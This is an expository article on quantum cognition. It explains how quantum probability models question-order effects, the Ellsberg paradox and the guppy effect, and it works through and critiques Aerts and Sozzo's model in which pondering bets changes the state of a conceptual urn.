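# Quantum cognition: how pondering a choice is modelled as changing the state of a conceptual entity

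## Background: choices that shift with context, and two kinds of probability

Quantum cognition is a research programme in psychology and decision theory that models human judgement and choice with the probability rules of quantum theory. Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, describe these as the rules for assigning probabilities to events "without the physics". Much of the motivation comes from cases where people's answers and choices depend on things that ordinary probability theory seems unable to account for, such as the order of the questions or the options being compared.

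The order of survey questions can change people's answers. In a well-documented 1950 study, Americans were asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. In the group that heard this question first, 36 per cent said yes. In another group, which was first asked about letting American reporters into a Communist country such as Russia, 73 per cent said yes. A repeat in 1982 gave 55 and 75 per cent, according to Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*. The earlier question gave the second group no new information about Communist reporters, but it presumably raised the share of yes answers by making people think of equal treatment for both sides.

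Choices between bets can also shift with context. Because bets have definite payoffs, a short proof can show that these choices violate at least one assumption of the standard theory of choice.

### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described the best-known case in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are yellow or black in a proportion the bettor doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball at random. The table shows what four bets pay, in dollars, for each colour.

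| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| f3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| f4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Most people choose f1 over f2 and f4 over f3. Experiments have confirmed this pattern, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, give the usual reason for it. Bet f1 wins with a known probability of 1/3, while the probability for f2 could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Bet f4 wins with a known probability of 2/3, while the probability for f3 could be anything from 1/3 to 1. The midpoint of each range equals the known probability of the rival bet, and nothing about the urn suggests that yellow is more common than black or the reverse. People still prefer the known odds, and economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

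Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, cannot accommodate both preferences at once. The theory gives each outcome x a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it, and gives each event a probability. The expected utility of a bet f is the average utility of its payoffs, with the probabilities as weights:

W(f) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

When nobody supplies the odds, the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey a certain set of axioms chooses as if to maximise this quantity, using a single set of such subjective probabilities. Write p(R), p(Y) and p(B) for the probabilities of red, yellow and black. Then the table gives:

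W(f1) − W(f2) = [p(R) − p(B)] × [u(100) − u(0)]

W(f3) − W(f4) = [p(R) + p(Y) − p(Y) − p(B)] × [u(100) − u(0)] = [p(R) − p(B)] × [u(100) − u(0)]

The two differences are equal, so a person who prefers f1 to f2 must also prefer f3 to f4. Choosing f1 over f2 requires red to be more probable than black, and choosing f4 over f3 requires the reverse, so no assignment of probabilities allows both choices. A minority of people choose f2 and f3, which also contradicts the theory. The argument doesn't depend on the number of red balls, and it holds for any u that ranks 100 dollars above nothing. Dislike of risk therefore can't explain these choices, since it would only change the shape of u.

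These preferences break an axiom called the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that shared payoff should not affect the choice between them. Bets f1 and f2 both pay nothing on yellow, and f3 and f4 both pay 100 dollars on yellow. On the other colours, f1 pays the same as f3, and f2 the same as f4. Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Democrat won the next election and would also buy it if the Republican won. Savage thought the man should buy without waiting for the result.

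Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which "many reasonable people neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's axioms, and he did not attribute the pattern to carelessness. He tried his bets on leading economists and statisticians. Some felt guilty about breaking the axioms and reconsidered. Others, including Savage himself, stood by their choices.

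The algebra shows that a fixed set of probabilities and the expected utility rule cannot both hold, but not which one to give up. One option is to let the probabilities differ between the two comparisons, so that a person treats black balls as scarce when comparing f1 with f2 and yellow balls as scarce when comparing f3 with f4. In *From Ambiguity Aversion to a Generalized Expected Utility*, Aerts and Sozzo (2015) base a quantum model of the bets on this idea. Another option is to leave the person's beliefs unchanged and change the rule for valuing bets, for instance by lowering the value of any bet whose odds are unknown. Economists have proposed several such rules, none of which needs quantum theory.

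### Classical probability and learning

Savage's subjective probabilities follow the classical theory, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put into axioms in 1933. The theory starts from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. An event is a subset of these possibilities. The whole set has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities.

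In classical probability, events are sets, so "A and B" is the same event as "B and A". In Busemeyer and Wang's example, a juror decides whether a defendant is guilty and whether to punish them. Under the classical rules, the probability that the juror decides on both guilt and punishment is the same whichever judgement comes first.

Learning enters through conditional probability. On learning that A is true, a classical reasoner replaces the old probability of B with

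P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

This is Bayesian updating. Suppose a bettor gives each colour in Ellsberg's urn a probability of 1/3, and a reliable witness to the draw then reports that the ball is not red. The probability of black rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. A person who only compares f1 with f2 learns nothing about what the urn contains, and so has no new fact to update on.

The same definition leads to the law of total probability:

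P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so P(B) must lie between the two conditional probabilities. People's choices sometimes violate this. Blutner and beim Graben discuss an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who asked students whether they would buy a non-refundable holiday in Hawaii after an important exam. Of the students told to suppose they had passed, 54 per cent would buy, as would 57 per cent of those told to suppose they had failed. When the result was still unknown, only 32 per cent would buy, far below the range of 54 to 57 per cent that a weighted average allows.

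Blutner and beim Graben trace the law to three assumptions. The event B must split completely into "B and A" and "B and not-A", the probabilities of those two parts must add, and conditional probability must be the ratio given above. Quantum probability drops the first assumption. But the holiday figures also have a less drastic interpretation. They break the law only if knowing the exam result gives a student information and changes nothing else. If the result also gives the student a reason to travel, as a reward or a consolation, then 54 and 57 per cent describe people in a different frame of mind from those still waiting, and an average of the two need not equal the third figure.

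### Quantum probability in the plane

Like classical probability, quantum probability assigns numbers between 0 and 1 that add up over mutually exclusive answers. But it represents an event as a direction in space (or, in larger models, a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace) instead of a set.

In two dimensions, the answers yes and no to a question A can be drawn as two axes at right angles. The state is an arrow of length one starting at the origin, and it determines the probabilities of all outcomes. Its projection onto the yes axis runs from the origin to the foot of the perpendicular dropped from the arrow's tip. Under the Born rule, the probability of yes is the square of this projection's length. If the arrow is at 30 degrees to the yes axis, the projection has length cos 30° ≈ 0.866, so the probability of yes is 0.75. The projection onto the no axis has length 0.5, so the probability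 of no is 0.25. The two probabilities always add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem.

Under the Lüders rule, the state after an answer is the previous state's projection onto the axis for that answer, stretched back to length one. After a yes, the state lies along the yes axis, so repeating the question at once gives another yes with certainty.

Another question, B, has its yes axis at 45 degrees to A's, on the same side as the arrow. The arrow is 15 degrees from B's yes axis, so if B comes first, the probability of yes is cos² 15°, or 0.933. If A comes first and gets a yes, the arrow moves to A's yes axis, 45 degrees from B's, and the probability of yes to B is 0.5. The probability of two yes answers is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 in the order A, B and 0.933 × 0.5 = 0.467 in the order B, A. Order matters here because each answer moves the arrow before the next question. *Reintroducing the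 Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) uses a drawing of this kind to explain a 1997 poll on the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore.

Two projections commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. In the plane, projections onto two lines commute only when the lines coincide or are at right angles, so the projections for A and B do not commute. Questions whose projections do not commute are called incompatible. Two different yes-no questions can be compatible, but they need a space with more dimensions. Wang and Busemeyer use one with four axes, one for each combination of answers. When all the projections in a model commute, the events obey the same logic as classical sets and the order of questions does not matter. In this sense, classical probability is a special case of quantum probability.

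A state can also change without anyone answering a question. A unitary change rotates the arrow, keeps its length at one and records no outcome. If the arrow in the example turns from 30 degrees to 60, the probability of yes to A falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Rotating the arrow back undoes the change, but a projection cannot be undone, because many different starting arrows end up on the same axis. In physics, as *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) explains, the unitary rule covers a system that does not interact with anything outside it, and measurement needs its own rule because it involves such an interaction. Pondering a comparison of bets acts on the state from outside, like a measurement, but produces no answer, so anyone who models it has to say which rule applies.

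The last tool is the amplitude, the number whose squared size gives a probability. In the drawing, amplitudes are ordinary lengths with a plus or minus sign. In the full theory they are complex numbers, each with a size and an angle called its phase. Phases don't affect the probabilities for question A, but they matter when more than one route leads to the same answer. In the example, a person can reach a yes to B through A's yes axis, with amplitude 0.866 × 0.707 = 0.612, or through A's no axis, with amplitude 0.5 × 0.707 = 0.354. If the person answers A first, the probabilities of the two routes add to 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, as the law of total probability requires. If the person never answers A, the amplitudes add before being squared, which gives (0.612 + 0.354)² = 0.933.

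The gap of 0.433 between these totals is the interference term. If the two parts of the state differ in phase by θ, the probability of yes to B becomes 0.5 + 0.433 cos θ, which ranges from 0.067 to 0.933. With a negative interference term, a quantum model can place the undecided students' figure below both of the others.

The phase does not affect the answers to A, so a modeller is often free to pick whichever value fits the data on B. Blutner and beim Graben, who favour quantum models, warn that such parameters may fit the data without explaining them. Drawing the state as an arrow can also mislead. *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making* (2026) argues that pictures of a state collapsing onto an axis introduce a degree of "conceptual mystification", in physics as much as in psychology. The arrow is a device for computing probabilities, and a good fit to survey data would not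 show that anything in the head jumps from one direction to another.

### Three accounts of what changes

These models take from quantum physics a specific way of computing probabilities, centred on the Born rule, but make no claim about quantum processes in neurons. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) explicitly separate them from "quantum brain" hypotheses. The models describe mental processes at a high level, and an entirely classical system, such as a neural network, could produce those processes. In *Quantum Cognition*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) treat the quantum method of computing probabilities as a commitment that the models share, which means that data could count against them.

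Researchers disagree about what the state describes and whether it has to be a quantum state. Aerts and Sozzo assign it to the thing the person is deciding about. They distinguish the physical urn from the urn as a situation that somebody thinks about, which they call a conceptual entity. A context is anything that acts on the entity from outside and can change its state, and comparing particular options before a choice creates a pondering context. On this view, weighing f1 against f2 changes the state of the conceptual entity before the person chooses, while the balls in the physical urn stay as they were.

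Wang and Busemeyer treat the state as belonging to the person. Their arrow represents what a respondent believes, and they argue that people often don't have an opinion already stored in memory when a pollster asks for it. Answering a question helps to create the opinion, and the new belief state then shapes the next answer.

Tull and Ozawa argue that a classical account is enough to explain data of this kind. They agree that the usual Bayesian models fail, because in those models answering a question does not change the underlying state, so order cannot matter. But classical probability also allows models in which every decision changes the state, and they prove that such models can reproduce essentially any data on successive decisions.

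## The Brussels view: a concept is an entity whose state contexts change

The Brussels view grew out of work on the foundations of physics. Diederik Aerts, who founded the group at Brussels Free University, had worked with the physicist Constantin Piron to derive the mathematics of quantum theory from plain statements about what experimenters do and observe. The psychologist Liane Gabora joined him in applying the same approach to concepts. Sandro Sozzo and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi co-wrote much of the later work, including the papers on decisions.

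### From opinion polls to the liar paradox

The group's first model of a human decision dates from 1995, as Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2024) recount in *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I*. One example the group discussed in those years was a child who says no when asked if she is hungry, accepts an offer of chocolate, and then says she is hungry. The offer seems to have changed her answer.

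Aerts and Sozzo (2015), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, use two survey questions to explain the reasoning behind the 1995 model. Suppose 21 of 100 people say they smoke. The probability of 0.21 reflects only the pollster's ignorance, because each person was already a smoker or a non-smoker before the survey. Now suppose 31 of 100 say they favour nuclear energy. Some of them probably had no opinion until they heard the question, and its wording helped to produce their answer. Aerts and Sozzo argue that classical probability covers only ignorance about existing facts, so answers that people form on the spot need a different theory. Tull and Ozawa's classical models, in which every decision changes the state, count against that conclusion.

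In *The Liar-paradox in a Quantum Mechanical Perspective*, the group applied the idea to a logical puzzle made of two sentences (Aerts, Broekaert and Smets, 1999). Sentence 1 reads "sentence 2 is false", and sentence 2 reads "sentence 1 is true". A reader who supposes that sentence 1 is true must infer that sentence 2 is false, then that sentence 1 is false, then that sentence 2 is true, and therefore that sentence 1 is true again.

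In the model, this pair of sentences is an entity with its own state. Before anyone reads them, the state is a superposition, a weighted sum of the vectors for the four stages of the cycle. Reading a sentence and supposing it true or false counts as a measurement, which projects the state onto one stage with a probability given by the Born rule. The inferences that follow are a unitary change, which carries the state deterministically from stage to stage. The original superposition is assumed to return when the reader stops thinking about the sentences.

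Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox*, makes this division explicit by recording whether the reader decided on each truth value or inferred it from the other sentence. Only the opening supposition is a real hypothesis, since every later step uses a value the reader has already inferred. He suggests that a provisional choice in deliberation may similarly change the situation in which the person made it, which can make the choice unstable. In their history of the programme, Aerts and colleagues likewise describe people in strong doubt swinging between options. They add that the swing may be too fast to notice in quick decisions, which would make the idea hard to refute, and they acknowledge that it still needs testing.

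### States, contexts and properties

When the group turned to concepts such as Pet and Fish, they first tried to describe the state of the person's mind, as most researchers in quantum cognition do. They gradually came to treat the concept itself as the entity. This broke with an older view of concepts as containers of instances, in which Pet is the collection of all pets.

In the version of the container view that goes back to Aristotle, something belongs to a concept if it has all the defining properties. But the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people treat membership as a matter of degree. For example, they rate an apple as a more typical fruit than an olive. Fuzzy sets can represent such ratings because they allow partial membership, but Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo point out in *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) that a fuzzy set is still a container. Gabora and Aerts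 see a deeper problem in *Contextualizing Concepts Using a Mathematical Generalization of the Quantum Formalism* (2002), which is that meanings shift with context. The concept egg is close to the concept sun if the egg is "sunny side up", and far from it if the egg is scrambled. They therefore describe a concept as an entity in a state of potentiality, which takes a definite form only in some context.

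Their formal framework is the State Context Property formalism, or SCoP. A SCoP model of a concept has five parts:

- Σ, the set of states the concept can be in
- M, the set of contexts that can change its state
- L, the set of properties it can have, such as "furry" or "can swim" for Pet
- μ(q, e, p), the probability that context e changes state p into state q
- ν(p, a), a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly property a applies in state p

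A concept is in its ground state when no particular context acts on it. A state p is an eigenstate of a context e if e leaves p unchanged, meaning μ(p, e, p) = 1. Any other state is a potentiality state for that context, and the change from a potentiality state to an eigenstate is called collapse. In *A Theory of Concepts and Their Combinations I*, Aerts and Gabora limit the basic theory to contexts that have no further effect if they immediately act again. The Lüders rule has the same feature.

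Nothing in these definitions is specific to quantum theory. The states need not be vectors, and the probabilities need not follow the Born rule. A SCoP model has the vector space of quantum theory only if it satisfies further axioms. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2018), in *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition*, acknowledge that the meaning of some of these axioms is still unclear even in physics. They adopt quantum mathematics for concepts because measuring a particle and judging a concept seem closely analogous. Evidence that contexts change the state of a concept therefore supports SCoP but does not show that the states are quantum states.

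### The guppy effect

The group's best-known example is a puzzle that Osherson and Smith described in 1981. People rate a guppy as a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but a good example of a pet fish. The usual rule for combining fuzzy sets gives the combination the lower of the two ratings, so it can't produce this result.

To study how context affects such judgements, Aerts and Gabora emailed a questionnaire to friends and colleagues. The 81 participants rated, from 0 to 7, how often they would expect each of 14 animals to appear as the pet in various situations. Aerts and Gabora converted the ratings into relative frequencies, and the table shows some of the results.

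| Animal | No particular context | The pet is a fish | The pet shows that its owner is weird | The pet is chewing a bone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Goldfish | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Guppy | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Snake | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Spider | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Context also changed the weights of properties. The weight of "likes to sit on owner's lap" fell from 0.76 with no particular context to 0.01 for a pet that is a fish, while "can swim" rose from 0.60 to 1.

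On the Brussels account, the column with no particular context describes the ground state of Pet, and each of the other contexts moves Pet into a new state. For someone who hears "pet fish", Pet is in the state it has when the pet is a fish, and in that state guppies are common. Aerts and colleagues compare the new state to a "contextualized prototype", a best example that depends on the situation. *Generalizing Prototype Theory* (2016) qualifies the account slightly, since it holds that Pet-Fish resembles Pet in the context Fish only "in great part" and has a ground state of its own.

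The ratings show that context matters, but they are a weak test of the theory. Participants judged how frequent the animals were, which is related to how typical they are but not the same. They also didn't regard guppies as unusual pets, since the guppy ranked fourth of the 14 animals even with no particular context. Bayesian updating also closely predicts the guppy's rating. Only two of the animals are fish, with starting frequencies of 0.10 and, for the guppy, 0.09. Learning that the pet is a fish should therefore raise the guppy's probability to 0.09/0.19, or 0.47, and the participants' ratings gave 0.46.

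The group's numerical model of Pet is fairly similar. In *A Theory of Concepts and Their Combinations II*, Aerts and Gabora use 1,400 basic states at right angles to one another, each standing for a very specific situation involving a pet. The ground state is a superposition that gives each of them the same probability. Guppies feature in 126 of them, so the probability of a guppy is 0.09. The context "the pet is a fish" projects the ground state onto 100 basic states, 46 of them with guppies, so the probability becomes 0.46. Aerts and Gabora chose these counts to match the ratings. All the projections use the same set of axes, so they commute, and the calculation amounts to counting cases. Features specific to quantum theory come in when they combine Pet and Fish into one entity, whose state need not split into a state of Pet and a state of Fish.

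Aerts and colleagues accept that the guppy effect isn't conclusive evidence of quantum structure, because some other rule for combining fuzzy sets could reproduce it. They put more weight on data from the psychologist James Hampton, who asked people whether things belonged to a category. 87 per cent said mint belonged to "food", 81 per cent to "plant" and 90 per cent to "food and plant". In classical probability "A and B" can't be more probable than A or B alone, so no single classical model fits all three figures. A defender of classical probability could reply, as with the holiday figures, that the phrase "food and plant" changes what people are judging. The Brussels group also holds that the phrase changes something, namely the state of the concept.

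### A context first, then a decision

The theory requires two changes of state to model a choice between bets, one when the person ponders the bets and another when they decide. *Explaining versus Describing Human Decisions* (Sozzo, 2019) describes both for Ellsberg's urn. In the ground state, red, yellow and black each have a probability of 1/3. When a person compares bets f1 and f2, their attitude to unknown odds acts as a context and moves the entity into a state with different probabilities. Comparing f3 and f4 moves it from the ground state into another state. The choice then acts as a measurement on the new state.

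Without the earlier change, the model could not explain the preference for f1. In the ground state, red and black are equally probable, so f1 and f2 have the same expected utility and the person has no reason to prefer either. A collapse at the moment of choice would come too late to give the person a reason.

The group describes the decision as a move from potential to actual. Before the decision, both answers are possible, and neither is an existing fact yet to be discovered. The interaction between the person and the situation then makes one of them actual.

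Sozzo attaches no probability to the effect of pondering, so a given attitude leads to a definite new state. Chance enters at the decision, because the state fixes only the probability of each answer. In SCoP more generally, a context's effect can be "deterministic" or "intrinsically probabilistic", according to Aerts and colleagues, and the group's models differ on this point. In the liar model, chance enters first, when the reader supposes a sentence true or false, and the deterministic inferences follow.

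In the model of Pet, even the context "the pet is a fish" works by projection, so it has a probability of changing the ground state, which is 100/1,400, or about 0.07. This number is hard to interpret for the experiment, where the questionnaire told every participant to imagine that the pet was a fish. The papers therefore offer no single rule for how a context changes a state before anyone answers.

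### What the entity is

In the urn example, the conceptual entity is the urn as the questionnaire describes it, not the physical urn or the participant's brain or beliefs. Sozzo says this is what the participant reads about, interacts with and decides on. The participant acts on the entity as a context, which is the role a measuring device has in physics.

The two accounts differ in the same way on opinion polls. Aerts and colleagues describe a respondent's answer that Al Gore is honest as a change in the concept of honesty, which moves into the state "Gore is honest", whereas Wang and Busemeyer would describe it as a change in what the respondent believes.

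The group calls its approach "operational-realistic". "Operational" means that every basic term refers to something experimenters do or record. They prepare a state by designing the questionnaire and its instructions, and they estimate the probability of an answer from the share of participants who give it. "Realistic" means that the state describes how the entity is at a given time, whether or not anyone measures it. All participants therefore face the same initial state, even though their answers differ.

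This realism is fairly modest. Aerts and colleagues grant that conceptual entities are "much less real than physical entities", and that experimenters sometimes have little control over how they prepare the state. The liar paper places such entities in a "cognitive layer" of reality, a mental construct that social and cultural influences shape. Aerts later proposed, conversely, that physical quantum entities such as electrons are concept-like. *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation II* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo, 2024) develops this idea.

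### Does the entity add anything testable?

A sceptic could say that this merely redescribes a person who thinks differently about pets after hearing that the owner is weird. Counting answers can't show whether the state belongs to the concept or to the person, because two models that use the same vectors and projections predict the same answers either way.

A changed state does not carry over from one participant to the next. Each new participant meets the conceptual entity in its initial state, much as a physicist prepares a fresh particle for each run of an experiment. Because the change lasts only while one person is thinking, it looks very much like a change in that person. Sozzo's account of the urn makes it even harder to tell a change in the entity from a change in the person, because the state after pondering depends on the individual's attitude to unknown odds.

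Aerts and colleagues concede that the choice between a belief state and the state of a conceptual entity is "to some extent just a matter of philosophy", and they see both camps as working on the same research programme. But they argue that an interpretation influences which models researchers think of. Treating concepts as entities led the group to represent combined concepts as superpositions, and they believe this would have been much harder if they had focused on beliefs.

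The holiday experiment shows what they have in mind. *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (2016) represents "passed the exam" and "failed the exam" as two states at right angles. "Passed or failed" is an equal superposition of the two, and counts as a situation in its own right. The probability of buying the holiday is then the average of 0.54 and 0.57 plus an interference term:

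0.32 = 0.555 − 0.235

This defence may be right about how the group found its models, but it doesn't show that the entity exists apart from people's thinking. Belief-state models use superpositions too. In the holiday example, the interference term is set to make up the difference between 0.555 and the observed 0.32, so the fit can't be used to support one interpretation over the other. The group has also found the guppy effect in the text of web pages, without asking participants any questions. But people wrote those pages, so the result is equally compatible with a theory about what people think.

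Sozzo shares Blutner and beim Graben's worry that quantum models may fit data without explaining them. To address this, he proposes describing the states and contexts of a decision first and only then translating them into quantum mathematics. For Ellsberg's urn, this would explain people's choices only if researchers could work out the state after pondering without relying on those choices.

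## Pondering Ellsberg's bets: the model worked through

Aerts and Sozzo model Ellsberg's three-colour urn as a conceptual entity whose state is a vector of length one in a space with three perpendicular axes, one for each colour. The vector has an amplitude along each axis, and under the Born rule the squared size of an amplitude is the probability of drawing that colour. Since 30 of the 90 balls are red, the model allows only states that give red a probability of 1/3. These states differ in how they divide the other 2/3 between yellow and black.

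The ground state divides it equally:

v₀ = (1, 1, 1)/√3

Each amplitude is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and its square is 1/3. Aerts and Sozzo choose this state because nothing in the description of the urn favours yellow over black. They also suggest checking it by asking people how many balls of each colour they think the urn holds, without mentioning any bet. They expect the average answer to be 30 of each.

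Pondering the choice between f1, which pays on red, and f2, which pays on black, moves the urn from the ground state to a state w1. Pondering the choice between f3, which pays on red or yellow, and f4, which pays on yellow or black, moves it to a state w2. For someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds, w1 is close to the state of an urn with no black balls, and w2 is close to the state of an urn with no yellow balls. In both states, the scarce colour is the one that makes a bet's odds uncertain, black for f2 and yellow for f3.

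*A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* assigns the state to the urn rather than the person because every participant reads that the proportion of yellow to black is unknown. This uncertainty is therefore part of the test and doesn't come from any one person's beliefs. That is a fair argument for a shared ground state, but it doesn't apply to w1 and w2, which vary from person to person.

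### The bets as operators

Aerts and Sozzo turn each bet into a "utility operator", a sum of projections in which each projection carries the utility of a payoff. With P_R, P_Y and P_B for the projections onto the red, yellow and black axes, the four bets are:

F₁ = u(100)P_R + u(0)P_Y + u(0)P_B

F₂ = u(0)P_R + u(0)P_Y + u(100)P_B

F₃ = u(100)P_R + u(100)P_Y + u(0)P_B

F₄ = u(0)P_R + u(100)P_Y + u(100)P_B

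The expected utility of a bet in a given state is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the squared length of the state's projection onto that colour. Write y and b for the probabilities of yellow and black in the state, so that y + b = 2/3. Then:

W(f1) = (1/3)u(100) + (2/3)u(0)

W(f2) = b u(100) + (1/3 + y)u(0)

W(f3) = (1/3 + y)u(100) + b u(0)

W(f4) = (2/3)u(100) + (1/3)u(0)

Neither y nor b appears in the formulas for f1 and f4, so each bet's expected utility is the same in every allowed state. The expected utilities of f2 and f3 change with the state. *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility* defines a bet as unambiguous if its expected utility is the same in every state. This definition works only because the model fixes the probability of red at 1/3. Vectors in this space can give red any probability from 0 to 1, and if the model allowed them all, f1 and f4 would count as ambiguous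 too.

Let D stand for the utility difference u(100) − u(0). Subtracting the formulas gives:

W(f1) − W(f2) = (1/3 − b)D

W(f4) − W(f3) = (1/3 − y)D

In the ground state both differences are zero. In any other allowed state, one is positive and the other negative, because y and b add up to 2/3. No single state therefore produces both of the usual preferences, which is why they contradict expected utility theory. Two states can produce both, because a person prefers f1 if black has a probability below 1/3 in w1, and f4 if yellow has a probability below 1/3 in w2. A small shift is enough, such as to 29 black balls in the first comparison and 29 yellow balls in the second.

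### Fitting the choices of 59 people

Aerts and Sozzo set numerical values for the two states using answers from an earlier questionnaire, which Aerts, Sozzo and Tapia (2013) describe in *Identifying Quantum Structures in the Ellsberg Paradox*. The three researchers sent Ellsberg's two pairs of bets, with an imaginary prize of 10 euros, to friends, relatives and students, who had to pick the bet from each pair that they would take in real life. Thirty-four people chose f1 and f4, 12 chose f2 and f3, seven chose f2 and f4, and six chose f1 and f3.

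Of the 59 participants, 40 preferred f1 to f2 (a share of 0.68) and 41 preferred f4 to f3 (0.69). Aerts and Sozzo later gave the total as 57, but this looks like a slip, since their four counts add up to 59.

They then looked for states that satisfy two equations, where b₁ is the probability of black in w1 and y₂ is the probability of yellow in w2:

(1/3 − b₁)D = 0.68

(1/3 − y₂)D = 0.69

The left-hand sides are differences in expected utility, and the right-hand sides are shares of participants. Since the two equations have three unknowns (b₁, y₂ and D), the fit needs a further condition. Aerts and Sozzo require w1 and w2 to be orthogonal, which means at right angles to each other. They also choose the phases so that the yellow and black amplitudes of w2 are 180 degrees out of step with those of w1, while the red amplitudes are in step. With y₁ for yellow in w1 and b₂ for black in w2, orthogonality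 then requires

√(y₁y₂) + √(b₁b₂) = 1/3

The solution has a utility difference D of 2.373. The table shows the states, and the numbers of balls are the probabilities multiplied by 90.

| State | Sizes of amplitudes (red, yellow, black) | Red balls | Yellow balls | Black balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀, before pondering | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| w1, pondering f1 and f2 | 0.577, 0.787, 0.216 | 30 | 55.8 | 4.2 |
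| w2, pondering f3 and f4 | 0.577, 0.206, 0.790 | 30 | 3.8 | 56.2 |

### Ordinary probabilities give the same preferences

All four utility operators use the same three projections, so the expected utilities depend only on the squared sizes of the amplitudes, not on their phases. Suppose a person gives red, yellow and black the ordinary probabilities 0.333, 0.620 and 0.047 when comparing f1 with f2, and 0.333, 0.043 and 0.624 when comparing f3 with f4. This person has exactly the same expected utilities as the quantum model. Savage's theory rules this out because it requires one set of probabilities for all choices, but each set obeys Kolmogorov's axioms. Switching from one set to the other removes the contradiction, and it doesn't require quantum theory.

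The phases do affect whether w1 and w2 are orthogonal, but the model doesn't need complex numbers for that either. Aerts and Sozzo give the yellow and black amplitudes phases of 28 and 9.3 degrees in w1, and 208 and 189.3 degrees in w2. Only the 180-degree difference for each colour matters, and it is equivalent to a minus sign. The real vectors (0.577, 0.787, 0.216) and (0.577, −0.206, −0.790) fit the data equally well.

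The phases could also matter if the model had a rule for pondering, but Aerts and Sozzo specify only the states before and after. If pondering worked as a projection, the Born rule would give a probability of 0.79 for moving from the ground state to w1 and only 0.07 for moving to w2. The two comparisons have no obvious reason to differ so much, and the probabilities would change with the arbitrary choice of 28 and 9.3 degrees. If pondering were a unitary change instead, it could lead to either state with certainty. But a unitary change can turn any vector of length one into any other, so this rule alone would not limit where pondering can lead.

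### Do people think the black balls are scarce?

Aerts and Sozzo interpret the probabilities in w1 as the subjective probabilities behind the choice. On this reading, people who compare f1 with f2 act as if only about four of the 60 balls of unknown colour were black.

Some participants did reason along these lines. *A Quantum Cognition Analysis of the Ellsberg Paradox* (Aerts, D'Hooghe and Sozzo, 2011) lists seven considerations drawn from the explanations participants sent with their answers. One was that there might be far fewer black balls than yellow ones, and another, for the second choice, was that there might be far fewer yellow balls than black ones. These match w1 and w2 well. Another was that somebody might have rigged the urn.

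Other explanations match less well. One consideration on the list was that it is better to bet on the situation one understands if things get too complicated. People who think this way may believe that the urn holds 30 black balls and still choose f1. Their beliefs about the urn stay the same, but they value a bet with unknown odds differently. One participant who chose f2 and f3 said she would have chosen f1 and f4 if more money had been involved, which also suggests that the choices depended on more than beliefs about the balls. Aerts and colleagues concluded that dislike of unknown odds is only one of several influences on these choices.

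The question that Aerts and Sozzo propose for the ground state could help to settle this. Researchers could ask people to estimate the number of black balls just after they compare f1 with f2. The average estimate should be near four if w1 describes what people have in mind, but it should stay near 30 if they keep their beliefs and just avoid unknown odds. Aerts and Sozzo report only choices, so their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

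### Shares of people and differences in utility

A more basic problem is that the fit sets a difference in expected utility equal to a share of participants. Expected utility theory doesn't fix a unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles D but leaves all preferences the same. A value of 2.373 therefore has meaning only because the equations assume that a utility difference of 0.68 corresponds to 68 per cent of people.

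This assumption fails for other results. In the ground state the utility difference between f1 and f2 is zero, so the equation implies that nobody would choose f1, although people with no preference should split about evenly. If half of the participants had chosen f1, the equation would require a utility difference of 0.5, and the model would describe an evenly divided group as preferring f1. Even if only a third had chosen f1, the model would give f1 the higher expected utility.

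The orthogonality condition makes the states almost independent of the data. Suppose the same share of people, s, choose the known odds in both comparisons. With Aerts and Sozzo's choice of phases, the solution has about 4.0 black balls in w1 and 4.0 yellow balls in w2 for any value of s. Only the utility difference, D = 3.46s, depends on s. The figure of about four balls therefore comes from the assumption that w1 and w2 are orthogonal, together with the choice of phases.

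With other phases, orthogonal states exist for any utility difference D above about 2.373. If D is 10, for example, w1 has 23.9 black balls and w2 has 23.8 yellow ones. Aerts and Sozzo chose phases that produce the smallest possible D and so the most extreme states. They don't give a psychological reason for making the states orthogonal.

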